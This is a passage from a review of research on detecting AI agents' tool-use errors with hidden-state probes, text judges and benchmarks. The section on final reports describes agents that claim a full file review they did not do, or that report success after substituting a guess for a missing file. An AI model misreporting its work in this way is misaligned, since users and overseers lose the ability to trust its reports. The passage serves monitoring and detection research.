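| New argument names | "recipient" becomes "target_addr" | 46.1 | 27.8 | 20.2 |
| All three | notify_relay | 59.6 | 39.1 | 28.4 |
| Similar tools added | email_draft_manager | 38.0 | 20.3 | 13.6 |

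(The rows for new argument names and for all three changes also count wrong arguments. The others count only wrong tools.)

Renaming the tool more than doubled Llama's error rate and multiplied GPT-6.1 Sol's by five. The error rates of two other strong models also rose, GLM-5.2's from 5.6% to 25.6% and Kimi K3's from 4.9% to 26.7%. All four stronger models ran with thinking turned off, so they might do better in normal use.

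The renaming was drastic, because the new names share no content words with the old ones. For example, the researchers renamed a currency tool fx_historical_lookup, deliberately avoiding the more natural get_currency_rate. The error rate also counts both calls to tools that don't exist and calls to the wrong tool on the list. In the currency example, the list still included currency_conversion.get_latest_rate, which a model might pick just because its name looks like the best match.

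A separate experiment gives better evidence that habit is involved. Qi and colleagues removed the tool list and sampled ten calls for each request. If seven of the ten used the same tool name, the habit had a strength of 0.7. Average strength ranged from 0.61 to 0.78 across six models. They then restored a list that either included the preferred tool or replaced it with an equivalent under another name and description.

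When its preferred tool was replaced, Llama chose wrongly on 18.3% of the requests where its habit was weakest and 79.0% of those where it was strongest. When the preferred tool was available, its error rate stayed at about 5–6% however strong the habit was. If obscure names alone had caused the errors, the strength of the habit should have mattered much less. This resembles the pattern for facts, where a model is more likely to reject a passage if it was already confident in its own answer.

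To test whether this conflict appears in the model's hidden states, Qi and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether the list matched the model's habit. The probes used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes its call. They were 87.2% accurate for Llama-3.1-8B and 85.6% for Qwen-3.5-9B, with the best results about 60% of the way through the layers.

When the researchers removed the tool list, accuracy fell to about 53% for tool names and 51% in a similar test on argument names. This control is weaker than it looks because nearly every request appears in both a matching and a conflicting version. Without the list, the two versions are identical, so no probe could tell them apart.

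A more informative control renamed a preferred tool, fetch_weather_info, to retrieve_weather_data, which a reader would still recognise. The probes could tell these lists from the originals with only 60–62% accuracy, so they respond to more than a changed name. But the names in the conflict condition, such as geo_obs_historical, are also harder to understand. The control matched the number of characters changed but not the clarity of the names, and Qi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out every explanation of this kind.

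Their strongest result uses only requests where the list conflicts with habit. The probe's score predicted whether the model would choose a wrong tool on these requests, with an AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.81 for Qwen. Since every request has a conflict, the probe can't get this result just by detecting one. The model's hidden state must carry some information about how likely it is to choose wrongly before it writes anything.

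This is evidence that some departures from the context can be detected from the model's internal state, and the probe didn't need labels for wrong calls to find them. But the evidence covers only a short, structured list of tools, and a misread result or document may not be detectable in the same way. The researchers didn't compare the probe with a model reading the same request and list, so the probe may not reveal anything that a reader of the text would miss.

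They used the probe to correct the model as well. Their method, EscapeGuard, acts only when the conflict score P is above 0.6. It then adds

1.8 × (P − 0.6) ÷ 0.4

to the attention scores of the tool names and descriptions before softmax turns those scores into weights. If P is 0.8, the addition is 0.9, which multiplies the tool list's weight by about 2.5 relative to the rest of the context. Llama's error rate on renamed tools fell from 50.4% to 8.6%. Boosting random parts of the context worked less well, so attention to the list itself seems to matter.

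Five earlier methods reduced errors by 6–10 percentage points when tools kept their original names but raised errors by 2–9 points when the tools were renamed. Qi and colleagues found that these methods also strengthened the models' habits. A product team that tested one of these methods only on its existing tools would see an improvement and might discover the problem only after the next software update.

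### Can probes catch a wrong call?

Other probes are meant to detect any kind of wrong call. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 750 single-turn requests each, with probes that read the hidden state at the last token of the finished call. Errors included broken syntax, invented tool names, missing arguments and plausible but wrong values. For models that were right more than 80% of the time, the probes mostly had an AUROC above 0.80. Perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.62 for models with about 8 billion parameters and 0.80 for those with 70 billion.

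The probes also worked on kinds of error they hadn't been trained on, with scores above 0.75 for many models. That suggests they detect something broader than one type of faulty call. But each score depends on few examples, because the test set has 225 calls per model, and a model that is right 90% of the time makes only about 22 errors.

*Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) describes its results as more encouraging than they are. Its probe, which reads the last layer at the tool's name, across the arguments and at the closing bracket, was 86% accurate for GPT-OSS-20B, 73% for Llama-3.1-8B and 74% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Giving the agent the same request three times and checking whether its calls agreed was 94–95% accurate, but this requires extra runs, which the probe does not.

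The published figures for that repeated-call check imply that about 24% of Llama's calls and 11% of Qwen's were wrong. If the probe was tested on the same calls, a detector that never flagged anything would have been about 76% accurate on Llama's and 89% on Qwen's, better than the probe on both. For all three models, the probe's recall equals its accuracy. The two are always equal when recall is averaged over good and bad calls in proportion to their numbers, so the probe's recall may not be comparable with the other method's.

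Neither study included a judge that reads the text. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh did, in a test of invented arguments. A simulated user revealed a goal a little at a time, and a hidden checklist recorded which arguments the user had supplied so far. If the agent filled in a value that was still missing from the checklist, the call counted as unsupported. The judge was a 4-billion-weight model trained on the same labels as the probe. These are the AUROC results for Qwen3-4B:

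| Method | Similar tasks | New kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.674 | 0.485 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.639 | 0.460 |
| Linear probe | 0.782 | 0.616 |
| Text judge | 0.915 | 0.884 |
| Latent Critic | 0.966 | 0.925 |

Entropy does badly, as it does on other confident errors. The probe does better, but the judge beats it easily and loses much less on new tasks. (The judge and the Latent Critic also had to deal with calls to the wrong tool, which the other methods did not face, so the comparison isn't exact.)

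The researchers' own method, the Latent Critic, combines the two approaches by using access to the model's internals to check a finished call against the text, as a verifier does. It is a small set of extra weights that process the conversation and the call alongside the agent, then output a verdict such as "ungrounded: date". Its lead over the judge nearly disappeared on new tasks with another model, Llama-xLAM-2-8B, where the critic scored 0.649, the judge 0.630 and the probe 0.514.

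In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) trained probes on ordinary runs of three open models, then tested them on ordinary runs and runs with deliberately altered inputs. The probes did not reliably outperform simple uncertainty scores in either setting, and they scored below chance for one model under one kind of alteration.

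This seems to conflict with the results from Yeats and colleagues, whose probes beat perplexity. One difference is that Bhandari and Lingthep read the last layer just before the call begins, when the model hasn't yet written the arguments. Yeats and colleagues read the end of the finished call and got their best results from middle and later layers. An error in an argument should be easier to detect after the model has written the argument.

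### Does the final report match the record?

Users often read only the final report. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five review tasks, such as checking a payments program before release, and asked them to read every file. They counted a file as read if a single line unique to it appeared in any tool result. Even by this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed a full review in its report or didn't mention that it had missed files.

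The share of incomplete runs with misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Both model families now have newer versions. Agents that wrongly claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file.

Software and a language model found these errors without a probe. The software used the tool results to list the files the agent had read, and the language model compared that list with the report. This works when a claim corresponds to something countable in the record, but other claims go beyond a real action in ways that are harder to count. In one case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent tested part of a plugin with a stand-in for the real client, and the test finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent then assured the user that the plugin would start normally,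 which the test didn't establish, and the plugin hung on the next attempt.

*Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) isolates reporting by giving every model the same record of tool calls, which includes a failure, and scoring only the report the model then writes. A model therefore can't raise its score by choosing better tools.

Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, used hidden states to predict whether an agent's report would overstate what it had done. They collected 3,210 runs from three open models, and 940 of those runs had misleading reports. In some tasks a file was missing or unreadable, so the agent could not do what the user asked. It could admit this, or substitute another source or a guess and report success.

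At each step, the researchers recorded the hidden state at the last token of the input. Their linear probe combines the state from the first step, an average of the last few steps, and the state just before the final report. They compared it with two language models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini, acting as judges. The table gives the AUROC, using the better judge in each case:

| Detector | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-12B |
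|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with the final report | 0.804 | 0.793 | 0.781 |
| Judge with the full record | 0.844 | 0.806 | 0.838 |
| MCAIR probe | 0.923 | 0.909 | 0.934 |

(The judges also saw the task and its files.)

This is the best result for a probe against text judges in any of these agent studies, but as in Rathmayr and colleagues' comparison, only the probe was trained on labelled examples. When Vijayvargiya and Lokesh trained their judge on the same labels as their probe, the judge outperformed the probe.

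The probe may also score well by detecting failed tasks rather than misleading reports. Every misleading report comes from a task that the agent could not complete, while many of the honest reports come from successful runs. If half of the honest reports came from successful runs, a rule that flagged every failed task would catch all the misleading reports and wrongly flag half of the honest ones. Its AUROC would be (1 + 1 − 0.5) ÷ 2, or 0.75, even though it ignores the content of the reports. Testing the probe only on failed tasks would remove this shortcut.

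MCAIR's probe doesn't use the report's text either. Its last measurement comes just before the agent writes the report, so it can only predict whether the report will mislead. The prediction depends partly on a measurement at the first step, before any tool has returned anything. Removing that measurement lowered the AUROC for Qwen3-14B from 0.923 to 0.871. Xu and colleagues suggest that the first step records what the user asked for, which the probe needs for comparison. The measurement may also just identify the kind of task on which the agent tends to mislead.

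A forecast can still be useful, because software can act on it while the agent is working. The average risk score was higher in runs that ended with a misleading report, and in some models this difference appeared in the early steps. When the score passed 0.5, the software prompted the agent to review its evidence. With an ordinary prompt, this reduced the rate of misleading reports from 73.6% to 16.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 57.9% to 19.3% for Gemma3-12B. Instructing the models to be honest, without any probe, reduced the rates to 33.1% and 37.7%, and using both methods reduced them to 9.8% and 14.0%. These comparisons don't separate the value of the probe from the value of the reviews, so reviewing at random moments would be a useful baseline.

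### Finding the first faulty step

If an early error spreads through the record, someone has to find the step where the run went wrong, because repairing the final answer isn't enough. Liu and colleagues' benchmark contains 693 runs from seven agent systems, averaging 7.6 steps each. People marked the responsible step in the 443 runs that ended in a wrong answer. The best of 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found that step 41.1% of the time, compared with 33.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 32.7% for GPT-5 and 8.7% for guessing.

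Errors in tool use were the hardest to locate. The five commercial models averaged 11.6% on them, and the best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 19.4%. Longer runs were also harder. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 40.3% on runs of up to five steps to 23.9% on runs of eleven or more. *AgenTracer* reports even lower scores for multi-agent systems, where reasoning models generally identified the source of a failure less than 10% of the time.

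These were the leading models of 2025, and Liu and colleagues deliberately made the benchmark hard by removing runs on which four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all agreed. Human annotators agreed on the responsible step only 77.9% of the time before discussing their differences, so a perfect score may not be realistic.

More recent models appear in HaluCheck, a benchmark from Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*. They took real agent runs and planted errors of three kinds: unsupported assumptions in planning, wrong tools or arguments, and misread results. Half of the test runs contain an error. These are some of the results, in percent:

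| Model | Error or not, English | First faulty step, English | Error or not, Chinese | First faulty step, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3 | 76.2 | 64.6 | 54.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.4 | 73.3 | 50.5 | 57.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 65.8 | 71.8 | 50.0 | 50.1 |

(The scores for the first faulty step cover only runs that contain an error.)

On the Chinese runs, GPT-5.4 was close to chance at judging whether a run contained an error. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 50.0% and never answered "uncertain", which is consistent with giving the same verdict on every run. Newer models have come out since this test.

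HaluCheck's errors are planted, while Liu and colleagues' benchmark uses natural errors and leaves out the easy cases, so the higher scores for locating the error on HaluCheck don't show that models have nearly doubled in ability. Training may not close the gap. When Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on planted errors, the models improved on HaluCheck but got worse on outside tests of agent runs.

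The two benchmarks also define an error differently. Liu and colleagues count a run as containing a hallucination if its final answer is wrong, so an agent that faithfully repeats a false web page can count as hallucinating. HaluCheck's category of misread results comes closest to contradicting a tool result. It covers runs in which the agent calls the right tool and then distorts or omits part of what the tool returned.

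Most of the studies on detecting agent errors test something else:

| Study | What the label compares | Does it test contradictions of tool results? |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | The call and the tool list | No |
| Yeats and colleagues | The call and a reference answer | No, only malformed or wrong calls |
| Healy and colleagues | The call and a reference answer | No, only malformed or wrong calls |
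| Bhandari and Lingthep | The call and a reference answer | No, only missing, malformed or wrong calls |
| Vijayvargiya and Lokesh | The arguments and the conversation | No, only unsupported arguments and wrong tools |
| Xu and colleagues | The report and the record | Partly, when a report hides a failure |
| Smyth and colleagues | The report and the record | Partly, for claims about which files the agent read |
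| Liu and colleagues | The final answer and the truth | Only mixed with other errors |
| Qiu and colleagues | The original run and a planted error | Yes, in about a third of the planted errors |

HaluCheck tests models that read the finished record, not probes on the agent that produced it. To test whether a probe detects misread results, researchers could give an agent the same call with two different results, such as "payment pending" and "payment complete", and keep the runs where the agent continues as if the payment had gone through. The agent's next sentence would be the same in both cases, but only "payment complete" would support it.
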